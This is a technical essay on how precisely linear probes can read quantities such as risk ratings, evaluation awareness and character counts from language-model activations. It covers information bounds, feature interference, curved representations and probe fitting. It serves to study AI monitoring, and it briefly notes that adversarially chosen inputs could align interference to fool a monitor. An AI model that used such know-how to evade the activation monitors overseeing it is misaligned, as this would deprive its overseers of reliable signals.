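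A partly trained network can also represent some values of s much more precisely than others. In one test on the simulated data, the input held the same amount of information at every value of s, but the amount that reached the later layers varied strongly and unevenly. Good precision at one level of risk is therefore weak evidence of good precision at another.

The bound also gives a way to detect overfitting without a validation set. If an unbiased network's mean squared error on its training images falls below 1/I, it must be fitting the noise in those images, because no unbiased estimator could do as well on new ones. In both datasets, the validation error was close to its minimum when the training error reached this bound.

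The test assumes little bias, a roughly constant I and enough data for the network to get near the bound. With too little data, overfitting can start long before the training error reaches 1/I. Probes often have too little data. For example, an evaluation-awareness direction estimated from 16 pairs of prompts has far more dimensions than examples.

### Why later layers can't add information

If a network computes its second layer from its first alone, the second can't hold more information about s than the first. Anyone who has the first layer's activations can run the network's next step and then use whatever reader works best on the second layer. The best reader of the first layer is therefore at least as good. This is the data-processing inequality:

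I(input) ≥ I(layer 1) ≥ I(layer 2) ≥ …

Here I is the full Fisher information. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the same principle at every layer using mutual information. Weimar and colleagues preferred Fisher information because the mutual information between two continuous variables is infinite when one is a deterministic function of the other.

Linear information can increase with depth, because a layer may convert information that only a nonlinear decoder could use into a form that a linear decoder can use. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe on each layer of the language model Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in the model's answer. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and levelled off at around 80 tokens.

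This fall probably occurred because each probe read a single token position, and a position can gain information from other positions. At layer 0, a token's vector reflects little more than the token itself. If a prompt opens with "this is a simulated scenario", the vector for a word in the next paragraph initially holds nothing about that opening, but attention can copy the information there a few layers later.

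The inequality still holds when all positions are taken together. Weimar and colleagues restricted their argument to networks without skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, and a transformer's residual stream is one long skip connection. But as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the residual stream is the only channel through which a standard transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. The vectors at all positions after layer 20 are therefore determined by the vectors at all positions after layer 19. The inequality can fail for the output of a single attention block, because the stream carries information around that block.

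*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that causal attention makes the state at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. A probe on the tenth token can't respond to a clue in the fiftieth, so monitors that read one position usually do best near the end of the text.

The last position can in principle hold all the information about s that the prompt does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for almost all parameter settings, different prompts give different final states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two prompts that shared a state. If every prompt has its own state, no information about s is lost, and the inequality becomes an equality.

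This doesn't make the information easy to extract. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but real models compute with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Two states can also differ only in ways that a simple readout can't use. Nikolaou and colleagues did reconstruct prompts exactly, but their algorithm needs the states at every position and tries candidate tokens one at a time, whereas a linear probe computes a single weighted sum.

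### Facts about the world and quantities the model computes

A monitor's maximum precision depends on what kind of thing s is. When s is a fact about the world, such as whether a conversation is a test or whether an answer is right, the activations can contain only as much information about it as the input and what the model learned in training together provide.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows how this limits a classifier. The classifier's average cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for inaccurate probabilities, is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true probabilities given the input, and can in principle fall to zero. The second is the uncertainty about the category that remains given the input, which no reader can reduce.

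Suppose developers test a model with a prompt that real users also send word for word, and 30% of the times it appears are tests. The activations are identical in both cases, so a monitor can do no better than give a 0.3 probability of a test every time. Its average loss is then 0.61 nats, and a larger model or a better probe would not reduce it. A similar limit applies to a probe that predicts correctness before the model has sampled its answer. If the model gets a question right in seven samples out of ten, the probe can at best predict that 70% chance.

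A quantity that the model itself computes has no such ceiling. The obvious example is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The model multiplies its normalised final state h by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Anyone with the final state can repeat the calculation. For the log-odds between two tokens a and b, the exact reader is even linear:

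log(pₐ/p_b) = (uₐ − u_b)·h

where uₐ and u_b are the two tokens' rows of the matrix. Inputs with the same log-odds still differ in many ways, so Σ is not zero. But none of that variation lies along uₐ − u_b, so a reader along this direction has no variance, and I is infinite up to rounding.

Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's uncertainty, meaning the spread of its predictions, from its confidence in being correct. Only the second has a ground truth outside the model. A perfectly accurate reading of a token's probability can therefore predict poorly whether the token is right.

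Many monitors try to measure a fact about the world by reading a quantity that the model computes, so their error combines the model's error in estimating the fact with the probe's error in reading the estimate. If a model's internal estimate of a message's stakes has a variance of 1 around the true rating, and a probe reads that estimate with an independent variance of 0.25, the total variance is 1.25. A perfect probe would only reduce it to 1, because the model's own error changes the activations just as a real change in the stakes would. A known formula separates the two errors for next-token probabilities, but nobody has a comparable formula for risk or test awareness, and it isn't obvious that the model computes a single quantity for either.

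### Interference between features

Even when the activations contain s exactly, a linear probe may read it with noise because other features interfere. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a lawsuit", that the model represents along some direction of the residual stream. Models seem to represent many more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a probe for one feature also picks up some of the others.

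Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the output of a linear reader v for feature i as

v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (v·wⱼ)fⱼ + v·ξ

where h is now the vector that the probe reads, fⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼ is its direction, and ξ is everything that the features don't account for. The middle term is the interference. It is completely determined by the input, but it varies between inputs that share the same value of fᵢ, so it counts as noise.

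If feature directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions, the dot product of any two has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. When k other features are active, each with a value of 1, their contributions add up to noise with a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of √(k/d). *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1 when the feature being read is fully active.

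This noise matters little for detection but a lot for graded readings. An absent feature and a fully active one are more than six standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1. But if feature values from 0 to 1 represented stakes ratings from 1 to 10, the same noise would produce an error of about 1.4 points. The figure of 100 active features is an assumption, since nobody knows the true number for current language models. Real feature directions also aren't random.

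Several results from 2026 concern how many dimensions a model needs for linear readers to work. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) required one fixed linear reader per feature that stays within a set error on every combination of up to k active features. About k² log m dimensions are enough, where m is the total number of features, and they proved that many fewer would not be. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) used random directions and required the readers to work only with high probability on a given set of active features.

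| Type of reader | Must succeed on | Dimensions that suffice, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination of k features | k² log m |
| Linear | a given combination, with high probability | k log m |
| Sparse optimisation (nonlinear) | every combination of k features | k log(m/k) |

The first two rows differ because of how the overlaps add up. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/64. With random signs, 100 of them add up to about 0.16. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6 and obscure the signal. Ordinary text will rarely make the signs align this way, but someone who chooses inputs to fool a monitor might find some that do.

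The logarithm is the price of reading all the features at once. Without other noise, Vompa's condition for an error below ε, except with probability δ, is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For k = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, reading m = 100,000 features together requires about 13,400 dimensions. A monitor that reads only one named feature (m = 1) needs about 4,200. The variances of independent noise and interference add, so any other noise uses up part of the same error allowance.

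### When a linear reader can cancel interference

Features with overlapping directions can be read without interference. Take w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Reading the first feature along its own direction picks up 60% of the second. The reader v = (1, −0.75) instead gives v·w₁ = 1 and v·w₂ = 0, so it recovers the first feature exactly. Garg and colleagues stress that a feature's reader has to be perpendicular to the other features' directions, even though the features' directions needn't be perpendicular to one another. However, v has a length of 1.25, so it amplifies unrelated noise.

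Setting a probe's weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′ produces such a reader automatically, because the second feature appears in Σ as a noisy direction, and Σ⁻¹ gives noisy directions less weight. The probe can remove the interference completely only if part of wᵢ lies outside the span of the other features' directions. If those features vary independently and their directions span all d dimensions, every probe picks up some interference.

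In that case, better weights may help less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues consider m independent features of equal variance in d dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as possible. Reading each feature along its own direction gives m/d times the squared error of the best linear reader. With ten features per dimension, the best reader therefore has a tenth of the error, but it uses the same direction scaled down by a factor of ten. This scaling reduces variance and adds a large bias, without cancelling any interference. It still leaves 90% of each feature's variance unexplained and wouldn't change the AUROC.

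Real features are rarely independent, and correlations between them can make them easier to recover. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia, treating each word as a feature. Words that tend to occur together got similar directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". If the features' covariance matrix has rank at most d, meaning that the features vary along no more than d independent directions, a linear reader can recover all of them exactly. Text only approximately meets this condition, so some interference remains.

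When a feature rises and falls with s, its contribution belongs partly to f′ and not just to Σ. But Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer lines up properly with the signal when test data have different correlations from the training data. For example, a risk probe might learn to rely on medicine names because they often appear in high-stakes conversations, and then give a high score to a pharmacy's stock list.

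Nonlinear readers have another way to avoid this noise. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model stores two on-off features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear reader explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A nonlinear reader can take a positive h to mean the first feature is on and a negative h to mean the second is on, and it errs only when both are on. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this reader explains 99% of each feature's variance.

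That success depends on the two features rarely occurring together. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe barely increases the number of features a model can store if the probe must work on every combination of features. Sparse optimisation does much better, but it requires the directions of all the features, and a monitor's developers usually have at best a rough estimate of one.

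## Counts and magnitudes in language models: curved codes with uneven precision

As a graded quantity s rises, a language model's mean activation vector f(s) often follows a curve that bends through several dimensions. Researchers call this curve a representation manifold, and use the same name for the surface traced when two quantities vary. The interference calculations instead assumed that each feature has one fixed direction in the residual stream and that its value sets the distance along that direction. The bending matters for monitoring because a linear probe measures position along a straight line.

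These curves are easiest to study when anyone can check the true value of s, as with the number of characters in a line of text or the size of a number.

### Counting characters in a line

Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts the next token also has to predict line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's input doesn't include the length of each token or the position of the margin, so the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

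In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 when the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, that word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model should predict a line break. A short word like "tin" would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each value of s, the number of characters since the last line break, they averaged the activations over all tokens with that count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these vectors. Within those dimensions, the means lie in order along a single twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles.

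A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but a high R² over a wide range is weak evidence that a probe can distinguish neighbouring values. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be 43, and the unexplained 1.5% of the variance would leave an error of about 5 characters, which is more than the length of an average token. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts also had a root mean squared error of 5, so the model's count itself seems to be noisy.

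The researchers also used a sparse dictionary, which approximates each activation vector by combining a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Ten features respond to the character count, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two of these features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them, so the ten together can closely reproduce the 150 mean vectors. The features cover the curve much as place cells in a rodent's brain, which fire at particular locations, cover a track.

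A monitor that used one of these features as its score would track the count badly, because the feature's activity rises and then falls as the count increases. Two counts on opposite sides of the peak can give the same score, and counts far from the peak all give zero.

The curve also affects the model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the mean vector for 42 characters with the mean vector for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change the prediction.

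### Why the curve bends

Normalisation steps in a transformer rescale activation vectors to similar lengths, so a code can't keep gaining resolution by using longer vectors. Suppose all 150 mean vectors have to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The longest straight segment in the ball has length 2, which puts neighbouring counts 0.0134 apart. A half circle with the same endpoints has length π and puts them 0.021 apart. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, information grows with the square of this spacing, so the half circle gives about 2.5 times as much information as the straight line. A curve that weaves through more dimensions can be much longer still.

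A model could instead give every count its own perpendicular dimension. This would separate the counts well but use 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 142. Gurnee and colleagues see the rippled curve as the best compromise between separating the counts and using few dimensions. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

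Fitting the curve into so few dimensions causes ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity between their vectors falls, becomes negative, and then rises again. The vectors for two very different counts can therefore be more alike than those for two moderately different counts.

### How attention builds the curve and finds the margin

Attention heads do most of the counting. For each token, a head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. Several heads in the first layer put all their weight on the last line break until a certain number of tokens has passed, and then spread it over recent tokens. Each head switches after a different number of tokens.

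One of these heads attends to the line break for about four tokens, and during that time its output favours counts from 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually short or long. The output of each head in this layer lies almost on a straight line, but the heads respond over different ranges, so their sum changes direction as the line of text gets longer and traces a curve. Five heads in the first layer gave an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers gave 0.97.

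To find the margin, other heads compare the character count with the line width, which the model represents along a similar curve at line-break tokens. These "boundary heads" rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between counts and widths is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream but close to 1 after this rotation. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the line has room for only a few more characters.

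Comparing the count with the width requires at least two dimensions. If each were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would rise steadily with no peak near the margin. Even with curved codes, one boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model removes this ambiguity by combining several heads whose responses peak at different distances from the margin.

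Later layers represent the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from mean activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

They also disrupted the count by inserting a pair of at-signs into ordinary text. In files that record changes to code, this pair marks a place where the line count may need to restart. In ordinary text, it drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break and made the model much less likely to predict a break where one was due. A probe that read the model's count perfectly would reproduce such errors.

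### Ages, temperatures and weekdays

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, varied the age, temperature, day or colour in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the activations also formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving the activations step by step from the mean for one value to the mean for another changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. Sparse dictionaries often split some stretches of a curve among many narrow features and covered others several times over, so individual features rarely showed the overall shape.

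A smooth curve through mean activations doesn't prove that the points between them represent anything. The standard example of a representation manifold is the ring formed by the seven days of the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether the arcs between the days represent intermediate values, using prompts about the time of day, prompts that left the weekday uncertain, and natural text. The results favoured seven discrete states over a continuous ring. A curve through the mean activations for ten stakes ratings would need a similar test before a reading of 6.5 could be treated as a distinct level of risk between 6 and 7.

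### What a straight probe misses

A linear probe uses the same weights w at every point on the curve, so its output changes very little with s where the curve runs nearly perpendicular to w.

Suppose the activations lie on the half circle f(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ from 0° to 180° and equally strong noise in both dimensions. A probe that is ideal near 0° reads sin θ. At 60° it captures only a quarter of the available information, and at 90° it captures none. Beyond 90° its reading falls, so it gives the same reading at 120° as at 60°.

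A mean-difference probe trained on the two ends of this half circle would have a different weakness, because it would be least sensitive to differences near those ends. It measures −cos θ, which changes by only 0.06 between 0° and 20° but by 0.35 between 80° and 100°. If risk followed a similar curve, a probe trained on trivial and very dangerous messages could separate the two groups easily and still rank the very dangerous messages poorly against one another.

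A single linear probe can work over the whole range of some curves. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that if a curve's coordinates are proportional to s, s², s³ and so on, a linear probe can compute any polynomial built from those powers, including s itself. Something similar may explain the high R² for character counts. But a probe that follows the steady trend makes little use of the dimensions in which the curve weaves back and forth, which provide much of the fine resolution.

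In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear probe trained on one part of a curve works on other parts. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. They call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation a belief, and in this experiment the true values are known. Varying the true mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along one curve, and varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 moved them along another.

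A classifier for nine values of the mean was 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% in the last. But when Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish 300 from 350 and applied it to other neighbouring pairs, such as 400 and 450, its accuracy fell with distance from the training values. The probe weights changed smoothly along the curve. They could estimate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining, so a set of local probes could cover the whole range with labels at only some of the values.

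They also moved activations in a straight line from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the predictions were centred on 500, their spread was well above the original standard deviation of 100. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. The straight path had left the curve and changed the spread as well as the mean.

### Small typical errors and rare large ones

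*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) gives two conditions under which Fisher information, a local measure, is enough to describe performance. The curve has to be smooth on the scale of the noise, and it must never arc back so that very different stimuli become confusable. (Noise that is correlated along a bent path creates a related conflict between local and global errors, as the simulations by Mahuas and colleagues showed.)

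An angle θ can be encoded as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), or on a folded curve, (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2. Both codes have length 1 everywhere, but the folded code changes √13 ≈ 3.6 times as fast with θ. If every dimension has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the folded code therefore has 13 times the Fisher information. However, after about 70° the folded curve passes near its starting point again, because the two faster coordinates have completed almost a full cycle. Enough noise can therefore cause an error of about 70° in the decoded angle.

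The table gives approximate errors for a reader that picks the nearest point on the curve.

| Noise σ | Plain code: typical error | Folded code: error implied by 1/√I | Folded code: chance of a jump of about 70° | Folded code: actual root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.6° | 0.004% | 1.6° |
| 0.2 | 11.5° | 3.2° | 4% | 14° |

At the lower noise level, the folded code is much better by any measure. Doubling the noise doubles the error calculated from Fisher information, but the actual error grows almost ninefold and exceeds the plain code's. Even then, 96% of the readings are within a few degrees of the true value, and the jumps account for nearly all of the squared error. A monitor with errors like these would look precise in most spot checks.

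Brains use codes of this kind. Grid cells in a rat's entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced positions as the rat moves. The cells form modules, each with its own spacing. One module's activity repeats at that spacing, so a reader has to combine several modules to find a unique position. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2013), in *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System*, worked out how closely such a reader approaches the Cramér–Rao bound.

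In their simulations, each module's period was the previous period multiplied by S/√I, where I is the information in the coarsest module and S is a safety factor. A smaller S makes the finer modules more precise locally but makes it easier to mistake one repeat for another. They simulated positions in three dimensions with 512 neurons per module. At S = 6, each additional module reduced the error by more than a factor of ten. At S = 5, the third module did not reduce the average error, because large mistakes offset the gain from finer resolution.

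Adding a module can make individual estimates worse. For one response of a smaller simulated population, with a true position of 0, adding a second module moved the best estimate from 0.59 to 1.05 and made the expected squared error five times larger. Fisher information would not show this because it is an average over all responses.

The ringing in the line-break curve is a mild form of the same folding. Whether it causes large errors depends on the noise and on how the curve is read. Frequent small errors and rare large ones can produce the same R² or mean squared error, so a probe's largest errors are worth checking separately.

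### Numbers on a logarithmic scale

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two magnitudes is proportional to their size. Someone who can just distinguish 10 from 12 dots would need about 120 dots to notice a difference from 100. The ratio of the smallest noticeable difference to the starting magnitude, 0.2 here, is the Weber fraction. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for the law in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

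Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences and averaged the activations for each number over the sentences. Cacioli then tested whether the distances between these averages followed the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. Cacioli did the same for durations and physical distances. The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers. For durations, a power law with slightly weaker compression than the logarithm fitted best in 13 of the 32 combinations.

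The models' behaviour followed this geometry much less consistently. When Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose from 75% for numbers 5% apart to 89% for numbers a factor of three apart. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is in the human range, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Mistral also scored 50% on plain comparisons of digits, because its answers depended on the order of the options.

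Both models performed at chance on durations and physical distances, despite the clear logarithmic geometry. They may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes, because the questions mixed units and the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were far apart. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit in this situation but did not run that test.

### Clear geometry in layers with little influence

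To test whether the models use these representations, Cacioli also shifted the activations along a direction that tracks the logarithm of the number. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic geometry was modest, this affected the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions, though it changed the answer probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points. In layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the ratio was 1.2. In Mistral, the corresponding ratios were closer, at 2.9 and 2.3.

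The direction came from a probe that fitted the 26 numbers perfectly (R² = 1) in every layer. With 4,096 weights and only 26 points, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including shuffled ones, so the perfect fit gave no information about the quality of the code or which layer to use. Cacioli did confirm that the main axis of variation among the 26 averages had a correlation above 0.8 with the logarithm. The later layers might still use magnitude through other directions or nonlinearly.

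Other work also finds gaps between what a probe can read and what a model uses. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The obvious method is to divide N by B to the power D. A linear probe at the token for D could read that quotient with an R² of 0.96. They then replaced the information that the output positions received from this token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N or B, the answer never changed, although the quotient did. If it differed only in D, the answer changed to match the other prompt in 99.8% of cases. The output positions were evidently using D from this token, not the quotient.

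*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the language model Qwen represents numbers along a curved manifold but compares them through linear representations. Interventions confirmed that these linear representations affect its answers. The curve that is essential for line breaks may therefore matter less in other tasks. A probe can accurately read a quantity that the model doesn't use, but its readings are then a poor guide to what the model will do.

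### Distance is not precision

How easily a reader can distinguish two values depends on d′, the distance between their mean vectors divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the line between them. Suppose the means for 10 and 11 are one unit apart, as are the means for 100 and 110. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second, d′ is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The spacing is logarithmic, but the precision doesn't follow Weber's law, which would require the same d′ for both pairs because their ratios are equal.

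If the noise is the same at every value, a logarithmic code produces Weber's law. With f(s) = a log s along a single direction, the slope is a/s, so the Fisher information is I = a²/(s²σ²) and the smallest standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is sσ/a. For σ/a = 0.1, this standard deviation is 1 at s = 10 and 100 at s = 1,000. Cacioli averaged over the five sentences, which removed the variation that would count as noise here. The distances were very consistent across the sentences, which suggests that the noise was small, but ordinary text varies far more than five short templates.

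The study's precision index is the inverse of the distance between the averages for neighbouring test values. At a fixed noise level, a larger distance makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart, so the index is high where precision is low. In a logarithmic code, the distance from n to n + 1 shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the index should rise with n. Cacioli predicted that it would fall, and for numbers it did in Llama but not in Mistral.

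The spacing of the test values probably explains the fall. In natural logarithms, the neighbouring values 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart, while 700 and 1,000 are 0.36 apart. After Cacioli divided out these step sizes, the index was nearly flat. This is further evidence for logarithmic geometry, but not for greater precision at small numbers.

### Why common values might get more precision

Efficient coding is the theory that a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to the values that occur most often. To derive a simple version, let p(s) be how common each value is, and suppose that the total resolution is fixed:

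∫ √I(s) ds = C

This integral is the length of the curve measured in units of noise, or roughly the number of steps along it that a reader can distinguish. When the noise is small, maximising the mutual information between s and the activations amounts to maximising the average of log √I(s):

∫ p(s) log √I(s) ds

Write g for √I. At the optimum, moving a little resolution from one value to another can't improve the average, so the derivative of p log g with respect to g, which is p/g, has to be the same at every s. This makes g proportional to p, and since p integrates to 1,

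√I(s) = C·p(s)

The smallest possible standard deviation is then 1/(C·p(s)), so a value ten times rarer than another has a minimum error ten times as large. If p is proportional to 1/s, then √I is also proportional to 1/s, and the minimum error is proportional to s, as in Weber's law.

In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of the integers from 1 to 1,000 fell roughly as n^−0.77. If the noise is constant, the derivation predicts a scale proportional to n^0.23. On that scale, the step from 100 to 1,000 would be almost three times as long as the step from 1 to 10, compared with 100 times on a linear scale. The measured exponent was about 0.01, so the scale was nearly logarithmic and the two steps were almost equal. The models therefore compress large numbers more than this version of the theory predicts. Cacioli notes that the evidence is correlational, since the study did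 not vary the training data.

Other networks fit the general idea. In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025), √I peaked at horizontal and vertical in an image network trained mostly on edges close to those orientations. Modell and colleagues found that the years 1900 to 1999 lie in order along a curve in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Distances along the curve almost perfectly matched the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, so one year near 1999 takes up about six times as much of the curve as one year near 1900. Internet text probably mentions recent years more often, which would fit the general idea, but these distances need to be divided by the noise before they count as precision.

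The widening features in the line-break study support the same conclusion, because low counts are more common, since long lines pass through them too. But errors in adding up token lengths could accumulate along a line, which would make high counts noisier regardless of how common they were.

The exact prediction depends on what the code optimises. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (Rast and Drugowitsch, 2020) sets out a general version in which a code maximises the average of some function of √I under a limit on neural activity. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) showed that, for a family of such objectives, precision varies as a power of p, with an exponent that depends on the objective. For example, minimising the average squared error under the fixed total used above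 makes √I proportional to the cube root of p, so a value 1,000 times rarer than another has an error 10 times as large, instead of 1,000 times.

*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) found that maximising information fitted biological data better than minimising squared error did. Language models are trained to predict text, which rewards a distinction only if it helps predict the next tokens, so neither objective necessarily applies to them exactly.

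For monitors, efficient coding suggests that activations may distinguish rare, extreme levels of risk less finely than common, moderate ones. Suppose that a probe's error is half a point at a stakes rating of 5, and that messages rated 9 are ten times rarer in the training data. If √I is proportional to p, the error at 9 would be 5 points, and the probe could hardly tell an 8 from a 10. If √I is instead proportional to the cube root of p, the error would be 1.1 points. In both cases the probe might still separate extreme messages from trivial ones, because they lie at opposite ends of the curve.

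The hypothesis could easily be wrong, because extreme risk may not be rare in training data. News and fiction describe disasters far more often than most people experience them, and safety training adds more examples. Testing the hypothesis would require many different messages at each of several high ratings, to measure both the noise at each rating and the distance between the means.

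## Fitting the probe: how many examples it takes to approach the bound

The bound 1/I assumes a probe with the best possible weights. Those weights depend on the slopes f′ and the noise covariance Σ, which an engineer has to estimate from labelled examples. Errors in those estimates make the probe less precise than the bound allows, so a poor probe doesn't prove that the activations lack information about s.

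### The best weights and the cost of using others

As in the derivation of the bound, a probe with weights w has a signal of wᵀf′ per unit of s and a noise variance of wᵀΣw. The information that it recovers is therefore

I_w = (wᵀf′)²/(wᵀΣw)

To compare w with the best weights, define a = Σ^½w and b = Σ^−½f′. This amounts to rescaling the activations so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The numerator is then (a·b)², the denominator is |a|², and the squared length of b is f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, which is I. Therefore

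I_w = I·cos²φ

where φ is the angle between a and b. The probe recovers all the information only if a is parallel to b, which means that w is proportional to Σ⁻¹f′. A probe that has a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction, after the rescaling, recovers 81% of I.

A covariance-adjusted probe uses an estimate of Σ⁻¹f′ as its weights, while a mean-difference probe uses an estimate of f′ alone. The two are the same if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but can otherwise differ greatly. For example, suppose two units have noise variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.9, and f′ = (1, 0), so that only the first unit responds to s. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). They give a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, so the information is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. The mean-difference probe gives the second unit zero weight, so it recovers information of only 1.

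For two classes whose values of s differ by 1, that is the difference between an AUROC of 0.95 and one of 0.76. The second unit helps only by cancelling noise, so keeping only the units that individually predict s would discard it.

### Why simple estimates of the information are wrong

Kanitscheider and colleagues studied how to estimate I from T examples at each of two values of s that differ by δs. Putting the sample means and sample covariance directly into the formula for I gives an estimate that is too high on average.

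One reason is that the formula squares the difference between the means. If a quantity has mean μ and variance σ², the average of T measurements is unbiased, but its square is too high by σ²/T on average. Random errors in the sample means therefore look like signal. The other reason is that the formula inverts the covariance. By chance, the sample contains too little noise in some directions, and the inverse gives those directions too much weight. For Gaussian noise, the average of this naive estimate is

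(2T − 2)/(2T − N − 3) × (I + 2N/(T·δs²))

With N = 50, T = 100 and δs = 1, activations that contain no information would give a naive estimate of 1.35. A probe fitted to them would separate its own training examples with an AUROC of about 0.79.

The usual remedy is cross-validation, which tests a fitted probe on examples that played no part in the fitting. This gives an estimate that is too low, because a probe fitted to limited data has imperfect weights. Kanitscheider and colleagues instead corrected the naive estimate for its known bias:

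Î = (Δμᵀ S⁻¹ Δμ/δs²) × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(T·δs²)

Here Δμ is the difference between the two sample means, and S is the average of the two sample covariances. The paper's definition of the two stimulus values contained an error, and a *Correction* (2016) confirms that the formula uses the full distance between those values.

In simulations of 50 neurons tuned to orientation, with 250 examples per orientation, the corrected estimate was within 11% of the true information and the cross-validated estimate was within 24%. Cross-validation needed 1,000 examples to match the corrected estimate's accuracy at 250, and about 25 examples per neuron to reach 90% of the true information.

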